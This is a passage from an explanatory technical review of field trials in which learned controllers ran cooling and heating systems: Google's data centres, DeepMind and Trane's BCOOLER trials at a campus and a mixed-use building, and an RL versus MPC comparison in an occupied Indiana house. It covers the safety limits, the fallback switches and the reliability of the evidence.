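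In 2018 Google let the system act directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that the operators had asked for this. The operators had learned some useful practices from the system's recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. In the new system, cloud software reads the sensors every five minutes, forecasts the effects of different combinations of actions, and sends the best permitted combination to the data centre, which carries it out. Nobody could carefully examine up to 288 decisions a day, so Google moved the routine checks into software and left people to supervise and to decide whether to leave AI control.

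### Eight safeguards

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, two of which work before a command reaches the equipment. First, the model estimates its confidence in each possible action, and the system discards the low-confidence ones. Second, the cloud software checks the selected action against limits that the data centre's operators defined, and the on-site control system checks it again against its own list. The on-site check still works if someone has entered a limit wrongly in the cloud.

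While the AI is running, the system continuously checks that the plant stays within its limits, and the cloud software and the plant communicate constantly. Without this communication, the plant could keep an old setting while the weather changed.

The other four mechanisms govern how the plant leaves AI control. If the AI breaks a limit, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state. The transfer is gradual, to prevent sudden changes. If the AI were supplying water at 50 °F and the old rules called for 44 °F, for example, an abrupt handover could start extra chillers within minutes, just when something else has already gone wrong. The old rules and heuristics stay in place as a backup, and a human can override the AI at any time.

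Gamble and Gao don't report how often the system left AI control or how often operators overrode it, so it is hard to tell how much each of the eight mechanisms contributed. All eight also depend on accurate sensors and well-chosen limits, and the trial with Trane had trouble with both.

As a further precaution, Google kept the AI within a narrower range of settings than it might have used. Google accepted smaller savings in return for reducing the harm that one bad forecast could do, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

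Within those bounds, the reported savings in electricity per ton of cooling rose from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. A ton is a rate of heat removal of about 3.5 kW. For example, a plant that started at 0.60 kW per ton would need 0.42 after a 30% improvement. Gamble and Gao credit the growth in training data, from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million over the period. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, was struck that the AI had learned to use winter weather to make colder water than normal, which lowered the energy needed for cooling.

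The 30% figure compares the plants' performance under AI control with their earlier performance. Weather, computing load and equipment change from year to year, and Gamble and Gao don't describe any correction for these changes. More data may well have improved the model, but the graph alone can't separate that effect from other changes at the plants.

### What Google has disclosed since

Google appears to have kept using learned cooling control but has disclosed little about it. The Star's *Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners of the corporate* (2022) reported that DeepMind's algorithms were still adjusting Google's data centres and that Google had begun offering a similar service to its cloud customers.

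In early 2025, Peter Pellerzi, a senior Google engineer who works on data centre construction, said in the Google podcast episode *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi* that the company had used machine learning to run its cooling plants for several years. He recalled savings of between 15% and 40%, but warned that he was not the specialist. He also said that the system uses weather forecasts, so it may turn a chiller down and speed up the fans and pumps because of the weather it expects two hours later, and staff at first wonder what it is doing. This makes an override awkward to use, because an operator who sees a chiller slow down on a warm afternoon has to decide whether the AI has made a mistake or has taken account of something the operator hasn't.

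By 2026, learned cooling control was missing from some of the places where a reader would expect Google to mention it. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google executives, attributes the efficiency of the company's data centres to better software, hardware and infrastructure. Neither its passage on efficiency nor Google's current web page on data centre sustainability mentions learned cooling control. This is weak evidence that Google has stopped using it. The method may have become routine, and with overhead down to 9% of the computers' consumption, there isn't much energy left to save.

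Gao now runs Phaidra, a company founded by former DeepMind staff. Phaidra's *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure* lists data centre partnerships from 2026, including one in September with the operator Aligned Data Centers. Phaidra says the product gives operators insights, which sounds closer to Google's recommendation system of 2016 than to Google's direct control system of 2018.

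Other developers also report savings. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 deployment of reinforcement learning (RL) from recorded data, which saved 14 to 21% in a working data centre. But Uptime Institute, a research group that serves the data centre industry, warns in *AI cooling optimization* (2026) that such figures are not always comparable and may be of little use to operators in judging their own sites. It adds that the industry still uses Google's 2016 result as its benchmark. Google's later trial with Trane found smaller savings but used a much better comparison.

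### A campus and a building with a clinic

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live experiments at a university chiller plant that cooled several campus buildings and at a commercial building with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The researchers all worked for DeepMind, Google or Trane, so the evidence comes from the companies that built the system.

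Their controller, BCOOLER, did supervisory control, choosing setpoints and switching equipment on or off. The alternative at each site was Trane's rule-based program, which the industry calls a sequence of operations. BCOOLER made twelve choices every five minutes. At one of the sites they were these:

| Choice | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Chilled water temperature (one setting for each of three chillers) | 40 to 52 °F (4.4 to 11.1 °C) |
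| Chilled water temperature in free cooling | 42 to 52 °F |
| Cooling tower water temperature | 40 to 100 °F |
| Condenser water flow | 700 to 5,400 gallons a minute |
| Pressure difference in the chilled water pipes | 12.5 to 20 psi |
| Number of chillers in mechanical cooling, and in free cooling | 0 to 3 each |
| Number of cooling towers, condenser pumps and chilled water pumps | 1 to 3 each |

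Free cooling chills the water without running the compressors when the weather is cold enough. BCOOLER used one set of choices for both free cooling and compressor cooling, and the plant ignored any that did not apply to the current mode.

With only four values for each of the seven continuous settings and 432 ways to choose the equipment, there are about seven million combinations. The software checked the limits on actions as it built each candidate, which cut the list to about 100,000. It tried more values close to the current settings than far from them. The search had to finish within a minute so that the decision still fitted the latest readings.

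BCOOLER had to obey 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings. A limit on an action might cap a chiller's setpoint at 42 °F, which software can guarantee by never proposing a higher value. A limit on a reading might require the water in the main supply pipe to stay below 45 °F for the next 15 minutes. Software can only forecast whether that limit will be met, because the temperature also depends on the weather and on how much heat the building produces.

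BCOOLER made its forecasts with ten neural networks of the same design, each starting from different random weights and receiving the data in a different order. Each network took 50 sensor readings and a candidate's twelve settings as input. It predicted the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each of the 24 readings subject to limits would reach. The system retrained the networks every day on the data collected so far. A month of operation supplied only around 10,000 examples, compared with the tens of millions at Google's data centres.

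Whether this counts as RL is partly a matter of judgment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts the Trane trial as an example, but not Google's data centre system, because no public first-hand source establishes what kind of controller that was. Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres. With a 15-minute horizon and no discounting, each of BCOOLER's decisions closely resembles predictive control with a learned model. The short horizon also meant that BCOOLER could not plan to cool a building in the morning for a hot afternoon. Its daily loop is more distinctive, because its own actions produced the training data for the next day's networks.

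### A margin for disagreement

The ten networks provide a safety device as well as a forecast. When they have seen many similar situations, their predictions tend to agree, and when they have not, the predictions usually spread out. BCOOLER added that spread to the forecast before comparing it with the limit. For an upper limit u, a candidate stays on the list only if

μ + α·σ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten forecasts, σ is their standard deviation, and α sets how much weight disagreement gets. Luo and colleagues used α = 1.

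Suppose the main supply water must not exceed 45 °F (7.2 °C). For one candidate, the networks' average forecast of the highest reading is 44.2 °F, with a spread of 0.5 °F. The sum is 44.7 °F, so the candidate passes. Another candidate has an average forecast of 44.6 °F and the same spread. The filter rejects it because the sum is 45.1 °F, even though the average forecast is within the limit. If the forecasts had been closer together, with a spread of 0.3 °F, it would have passed at 44.9 °F.

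One standard deviation is a modest margin. If the spread matched the true size of the forecasting errors and the errors followed a bell curve, a candidate exactly at the edge of the filter would break the limit about one time in six. The managers permitted some small violations, so this may have been a sensible choice. A more serious weakness is that the spread measures only how much the networks' predictions differ. If a sensor read two degrees low throughout the training data, it would bias all ten networks equally, and the spread would not reveal the error.

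BCOOLER ranked the surviving candidates in a similar way. It normally added the spread to the forecast, so it would choose a candidate forecast to use 300 kW with a spread of 5, which counted as 305, over one forecast to use 296 kW with a spread of 15, which counted as 311. For 5% of decisions it subtracted the spread instead, which made the second candidate look better, at 281 against 295. It then drew at random, favouring candidates with good scores. This exploration produced information about rarely used settings. At 288 decisions a day, it happened about 14 times on each day of AI control, in buildings where people were working, shopping and seeing doctors. Explored actions had to pass the same filter as the others.

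### When the forecasts ignored the settings

The filter is useful only if the networks have learned the effects of the settings, and at first they hadn't. Luo and colleagues had no simulator, so they started with less than a year of records from the rule-based program. The program always did the same thing in the same conditions, and many settings hardly changed, so a network could predict the data well from the weather and the load alone. When the researchers altered the settings in a test, the early networks' forecasts often didn't change at all.

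A network like that gives all 100,000 candidates nearly the same forecast, so the filter passes or rejects them all and the energy ranking is close to random. The usual test, average forecast error on past data, did not reveal the problem. The team therefore worked with cooling engineers to list a few dozen relationships that any sensible model of the plant should reproduce. For example, running two chillers took more power than running one when the building needed about 200 tons of cooling, but less at 800 tons. A network that predicted no difference failed that test, even if its average error was small. The team relied mainly on the score from these tests to decide whether to deploy a new model.

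Two changes helped. The researchers used only 50 of the 176 available sensor readings and chose separate inputs for different forecasts, which made it harder for the networks to rely on the weather. They also discarded the rule-based program's records and trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although there was about a tenth as much of it.

Luo and colleagues used rules based on engineering knowledge and past data to set the number of running chillers, the largest machines in the plant. A limit barred the chillers from switching on and off more than once every two hours, so the decision to stop one depended on the load two hours ahead, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The networks chose the remaining settings, so the trial tested a mixture of learned and rule-based control.

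### Three months of alternating days

Each trial ran for about three months, and control alternated daily between BCOOLER and Trane's rules, so both controllers had similar weather and a similar mix of weekdays and weekends. The researchers discarded the two hours after each handover because the previous controller was still affecting the plant. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the two controllers only within each group.

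That sorting can greatly change the estimated saving. Suppose the plant uses 200 kW in mild hours and 500 kW in hot ones under the rules, and 170 kW and 475 kW under the AI, savings of 15% and 5%. If 60% of the AI's hours are mild, but only 40% of the rules' hours are, the plant averages 292 kW under the AI and 380 kW under the rules. Comparing these averages gives a saving of 23%, more than the AI achieves in either kind of weather.

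BCOOLER saved 9% of the plant's energy at the university and 13% at the mixed-use building. The savings were largest in cool weather with a low load. On hot days with a high load, the machines ran close to full capacity, so the controller had few options. Some of the savings came from changing the condenser water setpoint, which the rules held constant. BCOOLER often set it lower, which used more energy in the towers and less in the chillers.

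Typical savings could be higher or lower than these figures. Luo and colleagues point out that engineers had improved Trane's rules while preparing the sites, so the AI might save more compared with an average plant. But the trials ran between warmer and cooler seasons, and the paper's data for one of them cover 19 July to 1 November 2021. Over a full year, the average savings would probably be lower, because cooling uses the most energy in summer, when BCOOLER had the smallest advantage. The savings also grew during the trial. Luo and colleagues suggest that better models, software fixes and cooler autumn weather contributed, but they can't say how much each did. They had no time to test the parts of the system separately.

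The percentages cover only the chiller plant's energy use, not the fans that move air around the buildings. Still, they are more credible than the 30% and 40% from the data centres, because both controllers ran the same plant in the same weeks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reasonably describes the evidence as two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

### Writing down what the managers knew

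The facility managers could look at a situation and tell whether anything was wrong. They had never had to list in advance, in a form that software could apply, everything that might be wrong. Luo and colleagues worked through long discussions with them and with Trane to produce the 59 limits on actions and 24 on readings, and some were far from simple. One had this form:

t ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)/(h₂ − l₂) · (o − l₂))))

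Here t is a measured temperature, and the other symbols are a mix of measurements and values that the manager chose and might change. The expression looks like a limit that changes with conditions. Suppose o is the outdoor temperature, l₂ and h₂ are 60 and 80 °F, l₁ and h₁ are 48 and 42 °F, and h₃ is 50 °F. The water may then be at most 3 °F warmer than a target that falls from 48 °F on cool days to 42 °F on hot ones, and never warmer than 50 °F. A manager would probably describe this as keeping the water colder when it's hot out. For example, when it is 70 °F outside, the target is 45 °F and the limit is 48 °F.

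The limits also interacted in ways that nobody had foreseen. At some five-minute steps, BCOOLER returned no action because every candidate broke at least one limit. This could happen, for example, if one limit lets a setpoint move by no more than 1 °F every five minutes and another caps it at 45 °F from 08:00. If the setpoint is at 48 °F at 07:55, no value at 08:00 satisfies both. A person would simply lower it to 45 °F over the next 15 minutes.

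The researchers found other excessive limits by comparing the two controllers. Several times the rule-based program had taken actions that BCOOLER would also have chosen if its limits had allowed them. In some cases a limit on a reading was so tight that both controllers broke it. Loosening a limit after an optimiser runs into it is risky, since the limit might be there for a good reason. Trane's engineers judged each case and worked out with the team which limit to relax, using the old program's behaviour as a reference.

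A limit can also fail without anyone noticing. While checking the data, the team found sensors that reported in different units from the limits. If the maximum was 45 °F and the sensor reported Celsius, a reading of 12 would pass, although 12 °C is about 54 °F. Other sensors had stuck on one value, jumped suddenly or given physically impossible readings. The checklist from the first site made the work at the second much quicker.

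As Luo and colleagues had hoped, reinforcement learning let them avoid building and maintaining the detailed physical model of each building that model predictive control requires, but they had to work on limits, sensors and tests instead. They conclude that no off-the-shelf algorithm would have worked, and that large-scale use depends on reducing the engineering effort at each new site.

They also chose a filter because of this difficulty. They had considered a soft limit, but found it very hard to get managers to set a penalty for each violation. A manager could say that water above 45 °F was undesirable and a little of it tolerable, but had more trouble saying how many kilowatt-hours a degree was worth.

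### A sensor two degrees out

BCOOLER also saved energy by compensating for a faulty measurement. Each chiller used a sensor on its outgoing water to reach its setpoint, while the 45 °F limit applied to a separate sensor in the main supply pipe. The two should have agreed closely, but in one case the chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher, so a setpoint of 45 °F produced water that the main sensor measured at 43 °F. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the main sensor's reading to 45 °F. This kept the water within the limit and reduced the chiller's work.

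The networks had learned the relationship between the two sensors from data, so no one had to program a correction. Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, which is fair if the main sensor was the accurate one, but the data show only that the two disagreed. If the main sensor was reading 2 °F low, the water in the pipe was really at 47 °F, and BCOOLER had used up a margin that the old program had left by accident.

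Repairing a sensor could also cause trouble. Luo and colleagues show a chiller sensor whose readings jumped after recalibration. If a technician corrected the chiller's sensor and the AI kept its setpoint at 47 °F, the main supply's own sensor would then read 47 °F, two degrees over the limit. Daily retraining would not remove the error at once, because the old data would still outnumber the new. Maintenance staff therefore need to tell whoever runs the learned controller when they work on a sensor, which a rule-based plant seldom requires.

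### The switch

The rule-based program controlled each plant by default. BCOOLER could send recommendations, but the building management system ignored them until its operator flipped a switch to accept AI control. Even then, the management system ran its own safety checks and could change an action before passing it to the equipment.

Control returned to the rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, or if it failed to produce an action because of a software fault or conflicting limits. The DeepMind and Google team could also switch BCOOLER off by hand if its recommendations made them uncomfortable, and so could Trane. After that, AI control could resume only when Trane switched it back on.

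This arrangement rightly makes the AI easier to stop than to restart. The team that built the controller had the strongest interest in running it, and could not turn it back on alone. The old rules, which served as the fallback, were known to work because they had been running the plant every other day. The EU rules on human oversight do not classify this kind of plant as high-risk, but the switch comes close to meeting their requirement that a system can be stopped in a safe state.

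The automatic fallback helped find faults as well as contain them. Luo and colleagues learned of some data problems only because the system had taken control away from BCOOLER. When a reading was briefly missing, the software filled the gap with a recent value, which kept the AI running. The fallback handled some problems that this substitution couldn't hide.

### The people in the rooms

Luo and colleagues state that BCOOLER kept occupants as comfortable as before by respecting the limits that the building managers had set. Their evidence is that sensor readings stayed within those limits most of the time, about as often as under the rule-based controls. They report no occupant survey, so the claim depends on the managers having chosen limits that keep occupants comfortable, and some of those limits changed during the trial.

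The claim is plausible for most people on most days. When a room gets too warm, its controls open a valve to draw more chilled water, so a two-degree difference in the plant's water temperature usually changes only how far the valve opens, and turning down the thermostat still cools the air. If the valve is already fully open, for example in a sunny corner room on the hottest afternoon, the room gets warmer and the thermostat no longer helps. Warmer water also leaves the air more humid. Patients in a clinic and older residents of an apartment might notice the heat or humidity sooner than shoppers who stay for half an hour.

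The occupants could not turn the AI off themselves. Someone who felt too warm could complain to the facility manager, who would presumably have had to ask Trane to turn it off. The occupants may not have known that there was anything to complain about, since control switched to or from the AI every day.

The same alternation would have made it easy to run a good survey. The managers could have asked people one short question on AI days and on rule days without telling them which was which. About 290 replies for each kind of day would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of satisfied people from 80% to 70%, and a university campus could collect that many.

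## An occupied house in Indiana: learned control against predictive control

In the plants that Google and Trane ran, the learned model set water temperatures and occupants still controlled their thermostats. In an occupied house in West Lafayette, Indiana, researchers from Purdue and Carnegie Mellon universities let software choose the thermostat setting every hour. They tested model predictive control (MPC) early in 2023 and reinforcement learning (RL) for a month early in 2025. Mulayim and colleagues describe their study as the first to compare the two methods in an occupied home.

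Such trials are rare. Khabbazi and Pergantis (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, counted 16 papers that tested RL on heating and cooling in real buildings and 638 that did not. For MPC, the counts were 90 and 2,148. The four earlier RL trials in homes lasted a total of 43 days. They advise testing for at least seven days and ideally a month or longer.

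### A heat pump with expensive help

The two-storey house dates from the 1920s and has 208 m² of floor space. Purdue's researchers insulated its walls with foam, fitted electric appliances and installed sensors throughout. The occupants are graduate engineering students, who are younger than most householders and probably more patient with experiments.

An air-to-air heat pump warms the house through ducts. Over a season it delivers about 2.5 units of heat for each unit of electricity, and less when it is very cold outside. When it can't keep up, electric heaters in the duct switch on in stages of 9.6, 14.4 and 19.2 kW. These give only one unit of heat per unit of electricity, so a good controller avoids them.

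An ordinary night setback tends to turn on the heaters. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (Pergantis, Priyadarshan and colleagues, 2024), the report on the 2023 test, describes a day when the setpoint rose from 20 to 22 °C at six in the morning. The heaters came on, and heating used 44 kWh although the outdoor temperature never fell below 2 °C. On a day that reached −7 °C, MPC used about a quarter less energy. It also let the house cool overnight, but it warmed the rooms gradually and used the heat pump for most of the heating.

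### Two controllers and one equation

Every hour, both controllers planned the next 24 hours. They used the same equation, which adds two terms to the one for the example office:

C · dT/dt = (T_m − T) / R_m + (T_out − T) / R_out + Q_c + Q_e

T_m is the temperature of the inner parts of the house's walls, floors and furniture, and R_m is the resistance between them and the indoor air. Q_c is heat from the equipment, and Q_e is heat from the sun, people and appliances.

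Engineers worked out the constants for MPC by hand from a month of records in late 2022, using steady nights for R_out and unsteady periods for C and R_m. They did not change the constants afterwards. The heat capacity C was 6.5 kWh per degree, more than three times that of the example office. They trained a separate statistical model to predict Q_e from the weather and the time of day.

MPC chose the plan with the lowest total of three costs, all in dollars:

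- $0.80 for each kilowatt of the day's highest power use
- $0.15 for each kilowatt-hour
- a price w for each degree-hour away from the residents' preferred temperature

The preferred temperature was 20 °C by day and 18 °C from midnight to six. The local utility doesn't charge households for their peak use, but the researchers included a charge to discourage use of the backup heaters.

The price w made comfort a soft limit. Every 12 hours, the software simulated a range of prices and chose the lowest one that kept the average predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD) below 10%. It then multiplied that price by 1.1 for the day and by 0.2 for the night, so that letting the house cool while people were in bed carried a smaller penalty. There was also a hard limit of 3 °C either side of the preferred temperature.

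### Copying the old controller, then changing the copy

The RL controller, Ibex-RL, grew out of an earlier controller, Gnu-RL, which Chen, Cai and Bergés (2020) tested for three weeks in a university conference room. Gnu-RL first learned to imitate the room's existing controls from past records, then adjusted itself every midnight. It cut cooling demand by 16.7% compared with the same month in earlier years, after a correction for weather. Although it imitated the records well, it cooled the room too far before meetings in the first week and supplied too little cooling in the second. By the end it held the setpoint reasonably well.

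Mulayim and colleagues had planned to use Gnu-RL in the house but found it unworkable there. Gnu-RL models a room with fitted numbers that have no direct physical meaning. Ibex-RL uses the house equation above instead.

Its training began with a month of hourly records from November 2023, when the ordinary controls ran the house. The software adjusted six constants describing the house and three weights describing its priorities. It looked for values at which its own plans would reproduce both the temperatures and the power use in the records. Formally, it minimised

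(1/M) · Σ [(T − T*)² + λ · (u − u*)²]

over batches of M hours, where T and u are the recorded temperature and power, and T* and u* are the values the controller would have planned. The researchers set λ at 1,000, which put most of the weight on copying the power decisions. The resulting model predicted the next hour's temperature with an error of 0.64 °C, against 0.41 °C for the hand-fitted MPC model. Other settings predicted temperature better but seriously underestimated the effect of the heating. The team preferred a close copy of controls that the residents already lived with.

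During the trial, the controller read the indoor temperature and the weather forecast every hour and chose the plan that minimised

O · (T − T_target)² + R_hp · P_hp² + R_bh · P_bh²

added up over 24 hours. P_hp and P_bh are the power of the heat pump and the backup heaters, and O, R_hp and R_bh are the three learned weights. The squares allow the software to find the best plan quickly and to calculate how the plan would change if a weight changed.

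Every midnight the controller compared its temperature forecasts with the measurements and adjusted the house constants to reduce the error. It also calculated the dollar cost of its planned temperatures and power use, with the same kind of formula that MPC used, and adjusted the three weights in the direction that would have lowered that cost. The weights needed adjusting because the squared formula only approximates what matters to the residents and the grid.

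Over the month, the weight on comfort rose steadily and the penalty on the heat pump fell almost to zero, while the penalty on the backup heaters stayed much higher. The agent learned to avoid the heaters by copying a controller that seldom used them, and the nightly updates preserved that preference, though nobody had told the agent that the heaters were wasteful.

The dollar formula for RL priced discomfort at a constant $3 per degree-hour, because the method couldn't repeat MPC's search for a suitable price. That is high compared with the possible savings. Keeping this house one degree cooler saves roughly 5 kWh a day, or about 70 cents, while 18 daytime hours at one degree below target would add $54 in discomfort costs. Even avoiding the largest backup heater would cut the peak charge by only about $15. Yet on a cold day the agent chose a setpoint of 19 °C when the residents wanted 20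 °C, and used 79.4 kWh, compared with 85 kWh for MPC on a similar day.

Mulayim and colleagues attribute this to the weight the objective gives to energy in extreme cold. Another possible cause, based on the arithmetic, is that the agent was still learning how much weight to give the residents' comfort. It planned with the squared formula, whose comfort weight started at the value that best fitted the old records and rose only a little each night.

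### What the house used, and how warm it was

For MPC, Mulayim and colleagues reused data from the 2023 test, when the team switched between MPC and the ordinary controls. They kept only days on which one controller had run for at least 20 hours. The RL agent ran from 23 January to 23 February 2025, and 23 of those days were usable. In the baseline, the residents chose the setpoint, usually a constant 21 °C, and the heat pump ran on its own controls.

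| | Baseline | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days analysed | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Period | December 2022 to April 2023 | February to March 2023 | January to February 2025 |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Average PPD | 7.6% | 9.3% | 14.1% |
| Electricity saved at the same outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Electricity saved after allowing for indoor temperature | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |

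For the first pair of savings, the researchers plotted each day's heating electricity against the outdoor temperature, fitted a curve for each controller, and compared the curves between −7 and 5 °C. This corrects for one month being colder than another. For the second pair, they replaced outdoor temperature with the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, which drives heat loss. This method doesn't count savings from keeping the house colder.

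The fall from 20.9% to 8.0% therefore means that more than half of the RL saving came from a cooler house. A rough check with figures from the 2023 test supports this. Without MPC, the house used about 4.7 kWh a day for each degree by which the indoor-outdoor difference exceeded 8 °C. On a day averaging −1 °C, that comes to 60.8 kWh at 19.9 °C indoors, 57.0 kWh at 19.1 °C (MPC) and 53.2 kWh at 18.3 °C (RL). The lower temperatures alone would save about 6% for MPC and 12% for RL, close to the gaps between the two rows of the table.

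Both ways of counting are legitimate. The residents' bill falls by the larger figure, but much of that reduction should not be credited to the software, because anyone could get it by turning down a thermostat. The baseline setpoint was usually 21 °C, while the schedule that both controllers aimed for averages 19.5 °C. The smaller figures are fairer for comparing the controllers with each other, and on those MPC did better.

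However, the margin is uncertain. In an earlier version of their analysis, Mulayim and colleagues estimated savings of 20% for MPC and 22% for RL, or 12.7% and 7.3% after adjusting for indoor temperature. The 95% confidence interval for RL was 14 to 30% before this adjustment and −1 to 15% after it, so the adjusted result is consistent with no saving. The adjusted interval for MPC was narrower, with an upper limit of 20%. These intervals measure the scatter of days around the fitted curves and don't account for changes in the house between winters.

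That omission matters more for RL than for MPC. The baseline comes from the winter of 2022–23, when MPC also ran, so both faced the same season and much the same household. The RL agent ran two winters later, and the comparison includes no baseline days from that winter. If the residents cooked more, kept a door open or replaced a leaky window in the meantime, the effect would look like a result of the controller. The Trane trial avoided this problem by alternating controllers every day.

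The later comparison also gave a lower estimate of the MPC saving. Pergantis and colleagues estimated it at 19% in 2024 (95% interval 13 to 24%), after allowing for indoor temperature, and the corresponding later figure is 11.3%. The 2024 calculation assumed that heating starts at an indoor-outdoor difference of 8 °C under every controller, while the later one fitted this difference separately for each. That probably explains part of the change. The later comparison also used a different selection of days.

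Even so, this is better evidence than most home trials provide. Pergantis and colleagues reviewed 12 earlier trials. Those that controlled a whole house and used a measured baseline saved 15% on average, weighted by trial length. Trials that used a simulated baseline reported 26%, and trials in single rooms reported 36%. A cool room draws heat through the walls from its neighbours, so part of the energy saved in one room can come from extra heating in the next.

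MPC also made the backup heaters run at full power less often. In 2023 they ran at their full 19.2 kW in 48% of their starts without MPC and in 8% with it. For a utility whose grid is most heavily loaded on cold mornings, this may be worth more than the energy saved. MPC cut the heaters' energy use by an estimated 38%, but that estimate is based on 19 days of similar weather, only four of them with MPC.

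### Three complaints

In the RL month the residents could fill in a short survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and they did so three times. The first report came on the second day, when the agent was still close to its imitation stage and was choosing low setpoints. The other two came on 13 and 15 February, when it was −11 °C and 0 °C outside. Both times the setpoint and the indoor temperature were 18 °C, which the residents had said they wanted at that time.

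The 18 °C target applied only from midnight to six, so presumably someone was awake and cold then. People choose a night temperature for sleeping. Getting out from under a thick duvet may remove more insulation than office clothes provide, which raises the comfortable temperature by several degrees. With −11 °C outside, the windows and outer walls are also colder than usual, which a thermostat doesn't measure.

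Comfort may also depend on where in the house a person is. During the 2023 test, the residents sometimes felt uncomfortable whichever controller was running. Pergantis and colleagues traced the problem to ducts that distributed the air unevenly, and fixed it by adjusting the vents over several visits. A single temperature for a two-storey house is an average, so a resident who complains may be in the coldest room.

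The comfort limit in this house protected the residents from a controller that would have given up more warmth than they had agreed to. The report on the second day shows why that protection is worth having. But the limit was based on the preferences they gave when they set the schedule, and only the person in the room could tell if those were wrong for a particular night. The agent's reward counted degrees away from the schedule and left out the survey, so the agent could not learn from complaints. A controller that raised the target for a few hours after each complaint would have dealt with both in February using a few more kilowatt-hours.

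Three reports in a month is a small number, but it is weak evidence of how RL compares with MPC, because people who have to start a survey themselves will report less than people who receive one, particularly at night. In 2023 the researchers surveyed the two residents periodically, and at least one of them reported discomfort in 4.8% of 793 hours with MPC (about 38 hours) and 4.6% of 724 hours without it (about 33 hours).

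The PPD figures suggest that the house was cooler and less comfortable under RL, with an average of 14.1% and a worst hour of 29%, against an average of 9.3% under MPC. The method's weakness is that the researchers had to assume what the residents wore and did. The figures also depend on the thermometer's location, which affected the trial in other ways too.

### Four layers under the agent

The agent had no simulator of the house to practise in. The first safeguard was the imitation stage, so the agent began by behaving much like the old controls. This worked only partly, given the complaint on the second day.

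The planning software also had hard limits on power, so no plan could ask for more than the heat pump or the heaters could supply. There was also a fixed minimum temperature of 17 °C, a degree below the WHO's recommended minimum. Without it, MPC's band of 3 °C around the preferred temperature would have allowed 15 °C at night. The fixed minimum did not take effect during the February complaints, because the house was at 18 °C.

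The strongest safety layer came from the manufacturer's thermostat, not from a choice by the researchers. The thermostat accepted only temperature setpoints, so neither controller could control the compressor directly. The heat pump's own controls typically keep the compressor above a minimum speed, limit how fast that speed changes, enforce minimum on and off times, and occasionally reverse the refrigerant flow to melt frost. A bad decision by the agent could make the house cold or waste electricity, but it could not directly damage the heat pump.

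### From planned power to a rounded setpoint

This arrangement caused much of the trouble. Both controllers planned the heat pump's power use in kilowatts but had to control it through a temperature setpoint. Each rounded the temperature it expected an hour later to the nearest half degree, the finest step the thermostat accepted, and sent that as the setpoint. It then relied on the heat pump to use about as much power as planned.

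Rounding alone can shift the setpoint by a quarter of a degree. With a heat capacity of 6.5 kWh per degree, this changes the heat needed in an hour by about 1.6 kWh, a noticeable share of what the heat pump can deliver. Rounding a planned 19.3 °C up to 19.5 °C may therefore add enough demand to turn on a backup heater that would have stayed off under the original plan.

A second error arose because the controllers and the thermostat measured temperature in different places. The controllers measured the air returning through the duct, which reflects the whole house and gives finer readings. The thermostat used its own wall sensor, which often read warm enough to stop the heating before the return air reached the planned temperature. The house then used less energy and stayed cooler than planned. Under the baseline, a setpoint of 21 °C went with an average of 19.9 °C in the duct, which suggests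 the size of the gap between the two readings.

This steady gap does not correct itself. If the agent plans for 19 °C and sends 19 °C, the heating stops when the thermostat reads 19 °C, while the temperature measured in the duct is about 18 °C. The agent's reading is still too low, so it plans for 19 °C again, with the same result. The average PPD under RL is 10.1% when calculated from the thermostat's readings, instead of 14.1%. Mulayim and colleagues consider the lower figure the fairer measure of the agent's intended behavior, which is reasonable. But the residents lived in the air of the whole house, so the higher figure is the better guide to their comfort.

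Both errors also affected the nightly learning. The agent compared the temperature it had planned with the one it got, but it could not tell that the heat pump had stopped early, so it learned the shortfall as a property of the house. An outage caused the same problem more abruptly, by leaving a command in the record that never took effect. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using an hour's data for learning.

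Some of the learned constants made no physical sense. The constant for sunshine, which represents the heat the sun adds through windows and walls, turned negative, so the agent's model predicted that sunshine would cool the house. A planner using this model will run the heat pump to offset a heat loss that doesn't exist. The first fit already had a strange value of 26 °C for the temperature of the house's deep fabric, compared with the 20.6 °C that the engineers used for MPC. With the indoor air at 20 °C, the higher value has the same effect in the equation as adding a heater of nearly 6 kW.

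Such values can still give tolerable forecasts, but only in conditions like those in the data, because an error in one constant can cancel an error in another. The house had mostly stayed close to its usual temperatures, so the effects of the sun, the walls and the heating could not be clearly separated in the records. *Ibex-RL*, the code released by INFERLab at Carnegie Mellon, has an option to add random noise to the agent's actions, which produces more informative data. The researchers did not deliberately disturb the system in the house, because they wanted normal operation and disturbing it would have made people uncomfortable. Requiring the sunshine constant to be zero or higher would have ruled out the worst of these values without causing discomfort.

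Mulayim and colleagues suspect that the false sunshine constant made RL less efficient than MPC, but say only a controlled experiment could confirm this. Earlier work also gives reason for caution. In a simulated office, Chen and colleagues compared two ways of updating Gnu-RL, one that minimised forecasting errors and one that maximised the reward. The version that minimised errors made better forecasts and used about 30% less energy than the ordinary controls, but it saved that energy by leaving the rooms uncomfortable, with an average PPD of nearly 19% against less than 10%. An accurate model therefore doesn't guarantee good control, and a large energy saving may mean that something has gone wrong.

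### Six days of work per house

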